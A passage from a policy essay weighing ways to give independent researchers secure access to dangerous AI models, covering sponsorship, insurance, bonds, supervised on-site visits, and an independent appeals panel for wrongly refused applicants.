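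Sponsorship is cheaper than hosting because it often provides less. Under some agreements, the project becomes part of the sponsor, which employs the researchers and is responsible for their work. Under others, the sponsor only passes on the money and checks how the project spends it. A sponsor of the second kind could satisfy a rule that applicants must have an institution, but it would not know who was using the researcher's laptop. A developer should accept a sponsor's signature only for what the sponsor controls, and arrange security separately.

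### Insurance and bonds

Insurance could let independent researchers accept liability that they could never pay themselves. At the earlier price of at least $20,000 per careful researcher, a funder would need at least $1 million to insure 50 of them. Hosting costs about half as much per person when the developer caps the liability, and also makes a breach less likely. Insurance would therefore work better alongside hosting than in place of it, perhaps to cover liability up to the $500,000 cap.

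A bond is a deposit that the researcher loses after a breach. An affordable bond would give researchers little reason to be careful. By the earlier liability calculation, someone with only a $10,000 bond to lose would cut their expected loss by just $80 if they spent $20,000 on care. The bond would still exclude people who could not spare $10,000.

The developer could instead bear the financial risk for a small number of independent researchers. It can afford a loss, and it can reduce the risk by controlling where and how they use the model.

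### Supervised visits

Working on site gives the developer that control. The researcher would use a locked-down computer at the developer's office or a host's facility, and couldn't copy the model's answers, lend anyone an account or connect to real systems. Someone with no institution who normally works from home would then present much the same security risk as anyone else in the room.

Twelve weeks of accommodation away from home at $150 a night would cost $12,600, before travel or lost income. But the cybersecurity study needs the helpful-only model for just part of that time. The researcher could spend ten weeks at home writing the tasks and testing them on the public model, then run them on site for two weeks. That would cut the accommodation bill to $2,100 and the time with the dangerous model from 60 working days to 10.

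Visits also exclude researchers who cannot leave children or sick relatives for two weeks, or who would struggle to get a visa. Supervised rooms at hosts in several countries would help with both problems and let critics of a developer work somewhere other than its own office. Unless the developer or the common fund paid for travel, the scheme would mainly serve people who live near San Francisco and London.

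### Somewhere to appeal

None of these remedies helps someone the developer has refused by mistake. Harrington and Vermeulen recommended fast-track appeals for researchers and, as a longer-term goal for policymakers, an access programme run through an independent intermediary.

An appeals panel would need fairly little staff time. In the earlier screening example, about 500 honest people and eight malicious ones were refused. If half of the honest people and all of the malicious ones appealed, the panel would hear about 258 cases. At three hours each, these would take 774 hours, or roughly half of one person's working year. If the panel were as accurate as the second look in that example, it would restore access to about 225 honest people and let in one malicious person.

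The panel should decide whether the developer followed its published criteria and had evidence for its decision. It could then order a fresh review by different staff. It probably should not be able to force a developer to hand over its most dangerous model, because the developer would still have to face the consequences. A detailed explanation of a failed check would help an attacker pass the next one, so the developer could give the applicant a general reason, such as a doubtful document or an insecure workplace, and show the full evidence only to the panel.

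A government agency hosting such a panel would need protection from political pressure. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the US government's AI safety centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An agency in that position would be poorly placed to hear complaints about a list the White House had helped to draw up. A body that developers fund through a fixed levy, with members they cannot remove, would be more independent of both the government and the developers.

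Even that body could not overrule a national security order. Anthropic argued in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Anthropic was able to negotiate with officials for the return of its models, but the foreign researchers who lost access were not. A law that sets up such a process should therefore let the people it excludes challenge the decision themselves.
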